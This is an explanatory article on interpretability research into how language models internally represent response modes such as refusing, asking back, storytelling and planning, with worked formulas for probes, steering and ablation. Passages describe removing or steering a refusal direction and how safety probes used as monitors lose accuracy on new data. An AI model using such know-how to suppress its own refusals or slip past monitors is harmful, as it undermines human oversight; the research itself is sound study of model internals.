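# How language models internally represent which mode of response they are in

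## What a response mode is and how researchers look for one inside a model

A chat assistant built on a large language model can give quite different kinds of reply to the same message. If a user asks, "How do I open a locked car without the key?", the assistant may explain how to do it with a wedge and a long rod, decline to help, or ask whose car it is and what make. If the conversation so far has been a crime story, it may reply in character as a retired thief.

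A response mode is what a model's output is doing at a given point, such as explaining, refusing, asking the user a question, reasoning, writing a plan, or playing a character. One reply can switch modes halfway or do two things at once. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of unanswerable questions about images, gives each response one main label and separately marks any response that contains both refusal language and a real attempt at an answer.

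Nobody has a complete list of modes. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) compared six models from different developers and wrote the labels only after looking at what the models did. Everyday requests with a mild conflict of values produced six labels: full compliance, compliance with a disavowal, partial compliance, refusal with an alternative, flat refusal, and a catch-all that mostly meant asking the user a question. Another set of prompts, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, revealed a mode missing from earlier lists. GPT-5 declined to show its reasoning but still gave the answer on 99 of 100 prompts, while no other model did this on any of them.

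Researchers try to find out whether the numbers inside a model carry a signal of the mode it is in or about to enter, and whether the model uses that signal or the signal merely accompanies the wording. If the model uses it, an operator could spot an unwanted shift early and perhaps reverse it. Otherwise, reading the text would work nearly as well. Outside researchers can study this only in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so most of the evidence comes from models of up to about 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the best systems of late 2026.

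### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, and these lists are called activations. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each list contains 8,192 numbers. We can picture each list as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions.

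The layers do not replace the list; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this way of looking at the architecture. With x for a token's list, a layer performs two additions:

x ← x + attention output

x ← x + MLP output

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, attention computes an update to the current token's list using that list and those of all earlier tokens, while the MLP, a small neural network, uses only the current token's list. The model adds each update to the list, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

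Each layer adds its output to the running activation, so a researcher can also add or subtract a vector partway through the computation. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of the prompt can depend on the whole prompt but not on the reply. Many experiments measure the activation at that token, which in a chat model usually belongs to the formatting after the user's message.

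### Four things a signal could be

If a classifier can tell refusals from answers by their activations, the activations differ in some way. That doesn't establish what the difference consists of, and researchers have used similar language for at least four different things.

A signal found inside a model may represent a property of the prompt rather than a response mode. To process a question, a model has to represent that it is ambiguous or mentions a weapon, and such properties accompany certain modes without being those modes. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguous questions but typically answer more than 95% of them and rarely ask for clarification. In those models, a signal for ambiguity would poorly predict clarifying questions. Jalal-Kamali's results also show that the prompt alone does not determine whether a model asks for clarification. On the same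 100 prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question 60 times, Llama 3.3 70B asked 42 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

The signal may instead reflect a choice about the coming answer, meaning that the activations already favour one mode before the first word, in a way that depends on the model as well as the prompt. "Choice" here doesn't imply deliberation. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of prompt tokens alone, and these could often predict whether a model would abstain, break a required format or give a low-confidence answer. The classifiers did somewhat worse on longer outputs, which would be expected if the model can still switch modes while writing.

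A running state is a signal that follows the mode token by token as the answer unfolds. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues replayed a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model dispute whether they are conscious. As the model took each side, its activations swung back and forth along a direction that normally separates true answers from false ones. A single measurement before the first word would not have detected these swings.

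Finally, the model may be able to report the signal in itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets four demanding criteria for such a report, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) summarizes. The report must be accurate, it must change when the internal state changes, the model must not infer it from text it has already written, and it must come from a representation of the state itself rather than a direct translation of the state into words.

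A model's account of its own mode is a weak substitute for a measurement. Even accurate predictions do not show that the model is reading its internal state. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, had four models predict whether they would refuse a request and then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. The models were right between 80.0% and 95.7% of the time, but much less often on requests they sometimes refused and sometimes granted. Gondil did not measure activations, and a model could do this well just by judging how harmful a request sounds. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested for that kind of shortcut on tasks in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input matched the models' performance. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering along emotional directions changed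 a model's numerical rating of its own state, but asking for the rating also disturbed that state.

### The formulas, with an example in two dimensions

The simplest measurement starts from two sets of examples, say prompts that a model refused and prompts that it answered, with activations from the same layer and token position. Let m₁ be the average activation over the refusals and m₀ the average over the answers. The difference-of-means direction is

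v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

where the bars stand for length, so that v has length one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, obtained the refusal direction from such a difference; a direction called the Assistant Axis concerns the assistant persona, the helpful character a chat model speaks as by default. The projection of any activation x onto v is the dot product

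p = x · v

which gives the distance of x along the direction and ignores everything else about x.

A linear probe is a classifier of almost the same form. It computes a score from a weight vector w and an offset b,

s = w · x + b

and converts the score to a probability with 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples. The weights need not point the same way as the difference of means. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the two 63° apart for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. In the same model, three refusal directions from three different methods, the probe among them, lay between 50° and 81° apart, yet a push along any of the three turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. Talk of "the" direction for a mode is thus a simplification.

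Two operations change activations during generation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, with a number α setting the strength and the sign:

x ← x + αv

Ablation removes whatever component x has along the direction:

x ← x − (x · v)v

In an invented model with only two numbers per token, the mean activation is (1, 2) for answers and (4, 2) for refusals. The difference is (3, 0), and dividing it by its length, 3, gives v = (1, 0). The two means project to 1 and 4, so the midpoint is 2.5. A new prompt with activation (3.5, 1) projects to 3.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3.5, which is past the midpoint, so it is classified as a refusal. The equivalent probe has w = (1, 0) and b = −2.5. It gives this prompt a score of 1, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 0.73.

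Steering with α = −2 moves the activation to (1.5, 1), on the answer side. Ablation moves it to (0, 1), which has no component along v. A typical answer projects to 1, so ablating the refusal signal overshoots an ordinary answer and produces an activation the model may seldom encounter. A push of size 2 along (0, 1) instead gives (3.5, 3) and leaves the projection at 3.5. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to v, which makes random directions a useful control.

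### Features, cross-validation and AUROC

Means and probes need labels, so researchers must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. People name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found a feature for the usual opening of a refusal but no concentrated feature for confidently making up an answer. Mode labels that seem natural to people may therefore not match any single feature.

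A probe trained on 100 examples, each an activation of 8,192 numbers, has so many weights that it will separate the training data perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation. They divide the examples into, say, five parts, train the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. They must also choose the layer using only the training parts, since picking the best of 80 layers on the test data inflates the result.

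AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing probes. But a monitor does need one, so AUROC can overstate how well a probe will work in use. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) set a cut-off that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one collection. The same cut-off caught between 19% and 34% in a second collection.

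### Four tests

Four tests separate a usable mode signal from a coincidence:

1. The signal is readable on cases the probe has not seen.
2. It beats a text-only baseline, a classifier that has the words and no activations.
3. Changing it changes behaviour more than an equal change along a random direction does.
4. It keeps its meaning as the text goes on.

A probe is harder to pass on unseen cases when they differ more from its training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones and got above 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Accuracy fell sharply on other datasets, which cross-validation within one dataset would not have revealed. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, so it classified nearly all of them as harmless.

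Comparing the probes with text classifiers explains much of the failure. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier counting words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% on the familiar data, so the activations added little. Tsatsos used a fairer set of prompts, in which both harmless and harmful requests contain alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. On these prompts, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier. On prompts from another source, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier fell to 0.64. For one of the four models, the probe barely outperformed the text classifier on those prompts.

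For refusals of factual questions, Kazei compared the probe's accuracy with that of the strongest of four baselines built from the prompt. The probe was more accurate by 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, 7.4 in Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, though the last margin was within the variation between test parts. Word counts are also a weak baseline. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared its probes with language models prompted or fine-tuned to classify the text, and beating those is stronger evidence of a mode signal. The margin can also depend on timing. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes barely beat the text baseline before the model reasoned and clearly beat it afterwards.

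Task format is the confound researchers most easily miss. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a probe on Qwen3-14B sorted deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three different datasets with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed dataset identity, the number of answer options and response length from the activations. This drop is weak evidence that the probe relied on format, because each kind of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so removing dataset identity also removes the label, whatever the model represents. The design therefore cannot distinguish reasoning from format. Their steering experiment is better evidence. Steering along the direction between two kinds of reasoning did not significantly outperform steering along 20 random directions (p = 0.286), which by their formula means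 that five of the 20 did at least as well.

The evidence is much stronger for asking back in Llama 3.3 70B. Jalal-Kamali's probe used the last prompt token to predict whether the model would ask a question instead of answering, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe on a one-billion-parameter model that had processed the same prompts but not written the replies reached 0.72. The gap suggests that the first probe detected something about the 70B model's upcoming response, though a larger model may simply represent the prompt in more detail. The interventions provide stronger evidence. Ablating the difference-of-means direction cut the number of questions back from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 prompts and from 23 to 5 on the other, while ablating a random direction left 19 and 23. Steering moved the rate from 0% to 86% across the range of strengths. However, the largest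 steering vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer, and the steering test had no random-direction control.

The choice of which behaviour to count also matters. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B toward refusal, every reply began like a refusal, but only about a third were refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced the same share of refusals. Counting only opening words would have wrongly suggested that the steering direction controlled the whole reply.

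Experiments check stability over a longer text less than any other requirement. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction that separated true from false answers in an empty conversation, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. False answers then projected further toward the "true" side than true ones did. In some conversations, steering along one direction had opposite effects on behaviour at different points. Sparse autoencoder features can have the same problem, since people who name a feature usually assume that its meaning stays the same throughout a text.

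## Telling explanation, instruction, narrative and code apart

Explanations, instructions, stories and code are easy to tell apart by their surface features, which makes it hard to study how a model represents these modes internally. Code has brackets, instructions have numbered steps, and stories have characters and past-tense verbs. Linguists call the variety of language used in a particular situation a register, and programs could sort texts by register long before chat models existed. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, reviews classifiers that use little more than word frequencies, parts of speech and sentence length. A probe that recognises a story from a model's activations may therefore be detecting the same surface features.

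### Genre in the activations of Mistral-7B

In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) wrote 669 prompts to draw out varied kinds of text and had a chat version of the open-weight model Mistral-7B answer them. GPT-4 Turbo split the answers into 3,914 chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each one instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People reviewed the labels and removed mistakes. The researchers then fed each chunk to Mistral-7B, averaged the activations over its tokens at every layer, and trained various simple classifiers on 80% of the data.

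On the other 20%, the best classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.98. For each category, F1 combines the share of chunks given that label that belong in the category with the share of the category's chunks that receive the label. Macro F1 averages these scores, counting rare categories as much as common ones. The same procedure reached only 0.71 on CORE, a collection of web texts that the researchers grouped into eight registers, such as news report, opinion and personal blog.

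As a control, the researchers replaced all of Mistral-7B's parameters with random numbers. Probes on this randomized model did worse on both datasets, which they took as evidence that the original probes read true representations. But the control doesn't rule out that the original probes relied on the words in each chunk rather than on a representation of genre. A random network still gives each token its own list of numbers, so the average over a chunk is something like a garbled word count. Training places words with similar uses close together, which would help a classifier even if the model didn't represent genre.

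Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues report no text-only baseline, but they did run the chunks through a separate text-embedding model and plot the results. The five synthetic categories formed fairly distinct clusters, while the CORE registers overlapped heavily. This suggests that the texts the probes classified easily were also easy to tell apart without Mistral's activations. The missing baseline could matter a great deal. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of replies that tell users what they want to hear, a word-frequency classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the activation probe for Gemma 3 12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B.

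The 0.98 is also the best result across several classifiers and many layers, and the researchers trained a separate probe for each dataset without testing either probe on the other dataset. A more fundamental limitation is that Mistral-7B was reading finished text. A model that reads a story to explain its plot would presumably produce "narrative" activations while its own response mode was explaining. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues leave predicting the category of upcoming text from the prompt to future work.

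### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

The study of Qwen3-14B by Sahoo and colleagues shows how hard it is to repair a confound after collecting the data. They used 250 problems from each of three benchmarks to represent three types of reasoning: logic problems from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, science questions from ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from examples), and αNLI for abduction. αNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations.

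Their probe reached its perfect score at layer 32 of 40. To remove the effects of format, the researchers predicted each activation from its dataset, option count and response length, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe scored about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, so they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

Because each kind of reasoning had a dataset to itself, the best prediction of an activation from its dataset is simply the average activation for that kind of reasoning. Leaving aside response length and a small penalty in the regression, the remainder is

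r = x − m

where x is the activation for one problem and m is the average over its dataset. The remainders average zero in all three groups, so a linear probe has no difference of means to find. Suppose that one number in Qwen3-14B tracked reasoning perfectly, with the value 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. The dataset averages would also be 1, 2 and 3, every remainder would be 0, and the new probe would have to guess. Sahoo and colleagues concede among their limitations that the regression may remove genuine signal, but they keep the stronger conclusion.

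They have a better argument that the probe detected format. ARC questions probably call for a mixture of reasoning types, so the output of a probe that tracked reasoning should sometimes have differed from the dataset label. It never did, which suggests that the probe detected which dataset each question came from. The model could still have a separate signal for reasoning that the probe didn't use.

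Their remaining checks add little. A classifier that saw only the number of answer options scored 33.3%, which is chance, yet they present this as evidence that the label can be predicted from that number. Since only αNLI has two options, a working classifier would identify that dataset every time and guess between the other two, for an accuracy of about 67%. The steering test used at most 15 problems that the model had previously got wrong, so few that it could easily miss a real effect. Steering corrected 40.0% of them and random directions corrected 31.7% on average, a difference of about one problem.

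Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they took to mean that the model used largely the same strategy throughout. With several hundred answers, chance would seldom give more than about 37%, so the reasoning texts did differ somewhat, though perhaps only in vocabulary.

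Better data would help more than further analysis of these 750 problems. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, notes a lack of evaluations that compare the same models on different reasoning types under consistent conditions. Sahoo and colleagues propose benchmarks that use one format for all three types, or comparisons of subtypes within a single dataset. The same confound can affect attempts to tell from a model's activations whether it is being evaluated or deployed.

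### Separating the mode from the format

One remedy is to keep the text around the probed token identical and change only what comes before it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages in which a user shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages end with the same sentences, but each opens with a clause that indicates whether the user wants recognition or criticism. Kwon tested each probe on phrasings of that clause that were not in its training data.

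A word-count classifier scored 0.48 on the new phrasings, about chance. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the label, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer, so perfect accuracy in the earliest layers suggests that the wording is revealing the label. A gradual rise is weaker evidence against this problem than it seems. The reasoning-type probe on Qwen3-14B also climbed from near chance to 100%, because information from earlier tokens must first reach the last token of a fixed prompt template, whatever that information is about.

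Kwon's design controls the wording well, but it measures the user's intent, not the model's response mode. Among users who wanted recognition, only 65% received a reply without unrequested feedback, although the probe identified their wish every time. Steering at layer 30 raised the share to 98%, but at the strength needed to do so, it could also override a user's explicit request. The model therefore often responded in the wrong mode even though it represented the request well enough for steering to use it. Role probes, which distinguish private reasoning from text addressed to the user, also control for wording by holding the text constant.

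Another remedy is to run the same prompt many times and compare the runs that end in different modes. This holds the topic, format and difficulty of the request constant. But a model given identical tokens computes identical activations, so the activations at the last prompt token are the same whether the run becomes a story or a list. A probe there can at best estimate how often each outcome will occur. The activations differ only after random sampling has produced different words, and a probe trained on them could be detecting those words rather than the mode.

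A text-only baseline is therefore necessary even when the prompts match. If a classifier that reads the activations beats this baseline, the model has already computed something from the text that the simpler baseline has not. The activations still contain no facts about the text that the text itself lacks, since the model computes them from it. If the label describes a future response, the activations can also reveal how this particular model tends to respond to the prompt.

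GPT-4 Turbo labelled the Mistral chunks by reading them, so a sufficiently good reader can recover the labels from the words alone, which limits what such a comparison can establish. For finished text, it is more useful to ask whether the model being studied represents the category itself and uses it when writing.

### Stories, lessons and plans

No published study appears to have combined matched prompts, a strong text-only baseline and an intervention to test whether a model represents that it is explaining, teaching or writing a plan. The closest experiments each supply part of the evidence.

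In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied stories and explanations by combining matched prompts with ablation. They rated passages from 1 to 5 on how prominent the characters were, how clear the sequence of events was, and how vivid the described world was. They then searched for sparse autoencoder features whose activity rose with the average rating, and found 2,529 in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B.

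In each of their 450 prompt pairs, one prompt asked for a story and the other for an explanation about the same subject, such as a teacher. The narrative features were more active when the models wrote stories. This comparison alone cannot separate mode from wording, because the models were already producing different texts. The ablations provide stronger evidence. Removing all the narrative features from Llama lowered the rating for characters by 1.53 points, while removing the same number of random features lowered it by 0.06. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which ablation had produced each story. In 78 pairs, a majority judged the story from the random ablation more narrative.

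Removing only the 416 features most closely tied to characters lowered the character rating of Llama's stories from 4.05 to about 1.67, just below the 1.78 its ordinary explanations scored. With those features removed, Llama responded to a request for a story about repairing a bicycle with general advice on how to repair one, which looks like a change of response mode.

The random control was imperfect because Liu and colleagues matched the number of features but not how strongly they contributed, and removing more strongly active features disturbs the model more. Some of the narrative features also had descriptions that mentioned only punctuation or the ends of sentences. Still, the damage was fairly selective. Removing the narrative features lowered Llama's score on choosing the right ending for an English story by 6.4 percentage points more than random ablation did, but the difference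 on science questions was only 0.3 points. Llama seems to use these features for writing stories, though they may help with characters and events without marking that the model is in story mode.

Teaching has been studied mainly through steering. *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defined seven tutoring moves, including giving a hint, stating the answer, and asking students to justify a step. Qwen3.5-9B wrote several replies to the same tutoring conversation, and a second model labelled them. Training then adjusted vectors at 12 layers to make replies with the desired move more likely than other replies to the same conversation. Because the compared replies shared a conversation, its subject could not explain the difference between them.

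At the strength used for the main comparison, steered replies made the desired move 88.9% of the time on held-out mathematics conversations and 80.6% of the time on a dataset not used in training, but only about 75% of the replies in each dataset still fitted the conversation. The moves were also hard to separate. At a lower strength, the vector for giving feedback produced that move 48% of the time. Subtracting the vectors for four moves that it tended to produce by mistake raised this to 73%.

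Fawzi and colleagues show that activations can control teaching moves, but they did not test whether an unsteered model represents its next move in the same way. Their training searched for any vector that changes the output, so it may have found one that the model does not ordinarily use. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) also compares replies to the same conversation, one from a particular tutor and one from an average tutor. This isolates the tutor's personal style, which may appear in hints, explanations and questions alike.

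The closest evidence on plans concerns a single step in mathematical reasoning: decomposition, or splitting a problem into smaller ones. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, used GPT-5 to divide reasoning texts into eight operations, including decomposition, recalling a formula and doing arithmetic. Probes on Qwen3-8B reached an average AUROC of 0.937 on held-out passages. The best word-count classifier reached 0.849, and one given only a passage's position in the reasoning reached 0.718.

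Further tests make wording a less likely explanation. Words that occurred in two operations had similar activations in the early layers, but in the middle layers their activations differed by operation. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the signal for that step weakened. Probes trained on correct solutions scored 0.955 on steps with factual errors and 0.971 on comparable steps without them, so they mostly tracked the kind of step rather than whether it was correct.

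The labels are imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 64 of 84 sampled passages. Jeong and colleagues did not test steering, so it is unknown whether changing the decomposition signal would make a model start breaking up a problem. Splitting a mathematical problem into parts also differs from writing a travel itinerary or a project plan for a user.

### One set of features per turn

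*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) adapts the sparse autoencoder, which needs no categories chosen in advance, to look for properties of a whole conversational turn. An ordinary sparse autoencoder works token by token, so its output quickly becomes unmanageable. With about 128 active features per token, a 351-token reply has almost 45,000 feature activations to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), many of these concern syntax or individual words.

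The turn-averaged version first computes

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

where x₁ to xₙ are the activations at the n tokens of one turn, and then trains an autoencoder to rebuild x̄. The whole turn now has about 128 active features. Details that vary from token to token tend to cancel in the average, while properties spread across the turn remain. Der and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about 1.6 million assistant turns, using activations from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B.

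Some of the resulting features resemble response modes. In a blog outline about car safety, one feature corresponded to outlines with Roman numerals and others to automotive advice and regulatory standards. A flowery sentence about neurons activated features for enthusiastic explanation, creative writing and figurative language. Other features had descriptions involving poetry, role-play, or declining a request for real-time information.

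In one example, the model answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). A turn-averaged feature described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" was active, while the ordinary features concerned only digits and arithmetic. The feature might detect errors, or it might respond to this type of puzzle, which Qwen2.5-7B may usually get wrong. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing its activation on correct and incorrect answers to the same puzzles.

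Der and colleagues compared the two methods more broadly by having Claude write the feature descriptions and judge how well they characterised 2,000 turns. Claude preferred the turn-averaged list to the strongest ordinary list 79.7% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the descriptions alone, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with ordinary ones, because averaging keeps the general character of a reply but discards the details that identify it.

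Feature descriptions can be misleading. Der and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B either to invent facts confidently or to admit uncertainty, and looked for features that were more active when it invented facts. The feature with the largest activity ratio was described as declining to predict uncertain future events, which is nearly the opposite of the behaviour. In a search for features of concise writing, the top-ranked feature was described as safety refusals and borderline harmful content. Contrasting prompts can find features that vary with a behaviour, but their descriptions do not reliably explain why.

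The researchers also tested whether features influence one another. They added a small push along one feature's direction throughout a turn and measured the change in features at later layers. The direction of the change nearly always matched their prediction. This supports their maps of how features interact, but it does not test whether a feature for outlines or stories makes the model write an outline or a story. The method also averages over the whole turn, so it needs the finished turn and gives a single set of features to a reply that begins as an explanation and ends as a refusal.

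## What is settled before the first word of the answer

When someone asks for help moving to another city, a chat model may begin by writing a numbered plan, which anyone can read in the output. A model may also determine something about its reply without writing it down, such as its length, the last word of a line of verse, or whether it will answer at all. Researchers call this latent or implicit planning and have to look for it in the model's activations.

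Before the first word of a reply, a model's activations depend only on the prompt. If the model then always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding), the prompt determines the entire reply, but only in the sense that the thousandth digit of pi is determined before anyone calculates it. It is more informative to ask whether a simple classifier can already read some property of the reply from the activations, and whether the model relies on that information as it writes.

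Chat models usually pick tokens partly at random. Since identical prompts produce identical activations, such a model can have at most a tendency, perhaps a very strong one, towards a particular kind of reply before its first word. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, demonstrated this with a guessing game. The prompt listed ten options and told the models to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov then asked which option they had chosen, their answers spread across all ten. When the prompt had named the secret option, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

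### What probes can read from the prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for six properties of a coming reply in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four were chat models, and the other four were their base models, trained only to continue text. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, which made them somewhat more flexible than linear probes.

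| Property of the reply | Task | Layers where it was most readable |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Ordinary requests | Middle |
| Number of reasoning steps | Maths problems | Middle |
| Which of four animals appears | Continuing a story with a new animal | Late |
| Which option the model picks after explaining | Common-sense multiple choice | Late |
| Whether the chosen option is correct | Medical and science multiple choice | All but the first few |
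| Whether the model's verdict on a statement is right | True and false statements | All but the first few |

The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones for the chat models and more weakly for the base models. For the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing in both groups. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked on a second set for the same task, though less accurately. Dong and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family, up to 72 billion parameters, and could read length and the choice of animal better in the larger ones.

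Random guessing is a weak baseline for these tasks because the prompt's text already gives clues to the answer. A request for an essay will get a longer reply than a request for a capital city, and a complicated maths problem will take more steps than a simple one. A story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a duck or a frog. A baseline using only the text could pick up these clues, but Dong and colleagues did not report one.

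To get more examples, they also cut replies off several tokens before the decisive point, such as the animal's name, and recorded the activations there. Some of the probes' success may therefore come from text the model had already written. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, avoided this problem for the animal task by repeating the experiment with only the last token of each prompt. On Llama 3 8B, they obtained F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, close to the original result. Scores were below 0.5 for most of the Qwen3 models they tested.

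The extra examples may also explain a pattern that Dong and colleagues found when they applied the probes at successive points in a reply. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an outline, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the overall goal. But if the training examples came mostly from the start of the reply and from just before the decisive word, the probes may have been less accurate in the middle because they were trained on fewer examples from there.

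The probes could read these properties much better than the models could report them. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their reply in tokens, the base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the actual lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better. The information may still have been available to the models. Because they seldom need to count tokens, they may be unable to convert a rough representation of length into a number.

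### Predictions that can be withheld

Ashok and May's probe used activations from layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and made a prediction only when its confidence exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold on separate data so that about 90% of the probe's predictions would be right. The share of prompts on which it made a prediction is therefore a rough measure of how often the outcome can be predicted before the answer begins.

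For refusals, the probe made a prediction on 83% of prompts in a collection of malicious and harmless requests, but on only 44% and 15% in two collections that mixed answerable with unanswerable questions. More than 90% of the predictions were right. The 83% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model had instructions to refuse malicious requests. A probe that only recognised such requests would have predicted most of the refusals without detecting any decision by the model.

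The tests of format failures are less open to this objection. In each test, every prompt asked for the same layout, either exactly three bullet points or JSON, a format for structured data, and the probe predicted whether the model would get it right. JSON failures were hard to predict. In two of three collections, the probe made a prediction on a little over 8% of prompts, and in the third it never made one. When it made a prediction, it was right at least 84% of the time. When the probe was used to predict whether a reply would show low confidence, it typically made a prediction on only about 4% of prompts.

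Ashok and May also tried to predict which option a model would pick after writing out its reasoning on a multiple-choice question. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the probe matched the final answer 88% of the time before the model had written anything. The reasoning may have made little difference to the answer, or the probe may have been detecting which option looked most plausible from the question. The probe's mistakes tended to fall on questions the model got wrong, which favours the second explanation, because a probe that detected the model's coming choice should do equally well when that choice is wrong. However, the model may also be less decided on hard questions, which could explain the same pattern.

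The two studies got different results when predicting whether the model would answer correctly. Ashok and May's probes were close to random, while those of Dong and colleagues beat chance, even though both groups used medical exam questions. Dong and colleagues used more flexible probes and included activations from partly written replies, and either could explain the difference. A weak result is to be expected, because a model's activations could hardly reveal that its answer will be wrong unless they contain some sign of doubt.

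The probe was only slightly less accurate on longer replies, with a correlation of about −0.06 between length and accuracy. Its accuracy depended far more on the position in the prompt where it was applied. In a reading-comprehension dataset, predictions from the first quarter of the question were almost random, and accuracy rose sharply at the last tokens.

### Ordinary text, and words that depend on later words

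These experiments tested coarse properties. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) instead tested how far ahead individual words are readable. Ma and Rui had three open-weight models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code, and used linear probes to predict the token that a model would write several steps later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a unigram baseline, which predicts from token frequency alone.

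This result doesn't contradict those on length or refusal. A model could be almost certain to refuse even if its eighth word could still be "help" or "with". The test may miss some information, since a probe trained on 1,000 passages had to choose among more than 128,000 possible tokens. Still, the result makes it unlikely that models routinely hold a readable draft of the coming sentence. The advance information is more likely to concern general properties of the reply, or words that the task constrains unusually tightly.

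Information that a probe can read from a model's internal state may have no effect on what the model writes next. Hanna and Ameisen note that a probe could easily predict the later output of a model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6, although such a model would have nothing to plan. They therefore ask for two kinds of causal evidence. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or idea causes the model to write it. In backward planning, that representation also shapes the words leading up to it. A model completing a sentence about the capital of Texas might represent Austin early on and later write it because of that representation. This would be forward planning only, because the model doesn't need to know the answer is Austin to write the "is" before it.

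The animal task did badly by this standard. Hanna and Ameisen used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took two story openings that had led to different animals and replaced the last token's activations in one, at every layer, with those from the other. If the activations at that position determined the animal, the model should have switched to the second one. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change. A probe had therefore predicted the animal with some success from activations that had little influence on the model's output. The relevant information may have been spread over many tokens, since the model could still use the earlier tokens of the original story, which the researchers hadn't patched.

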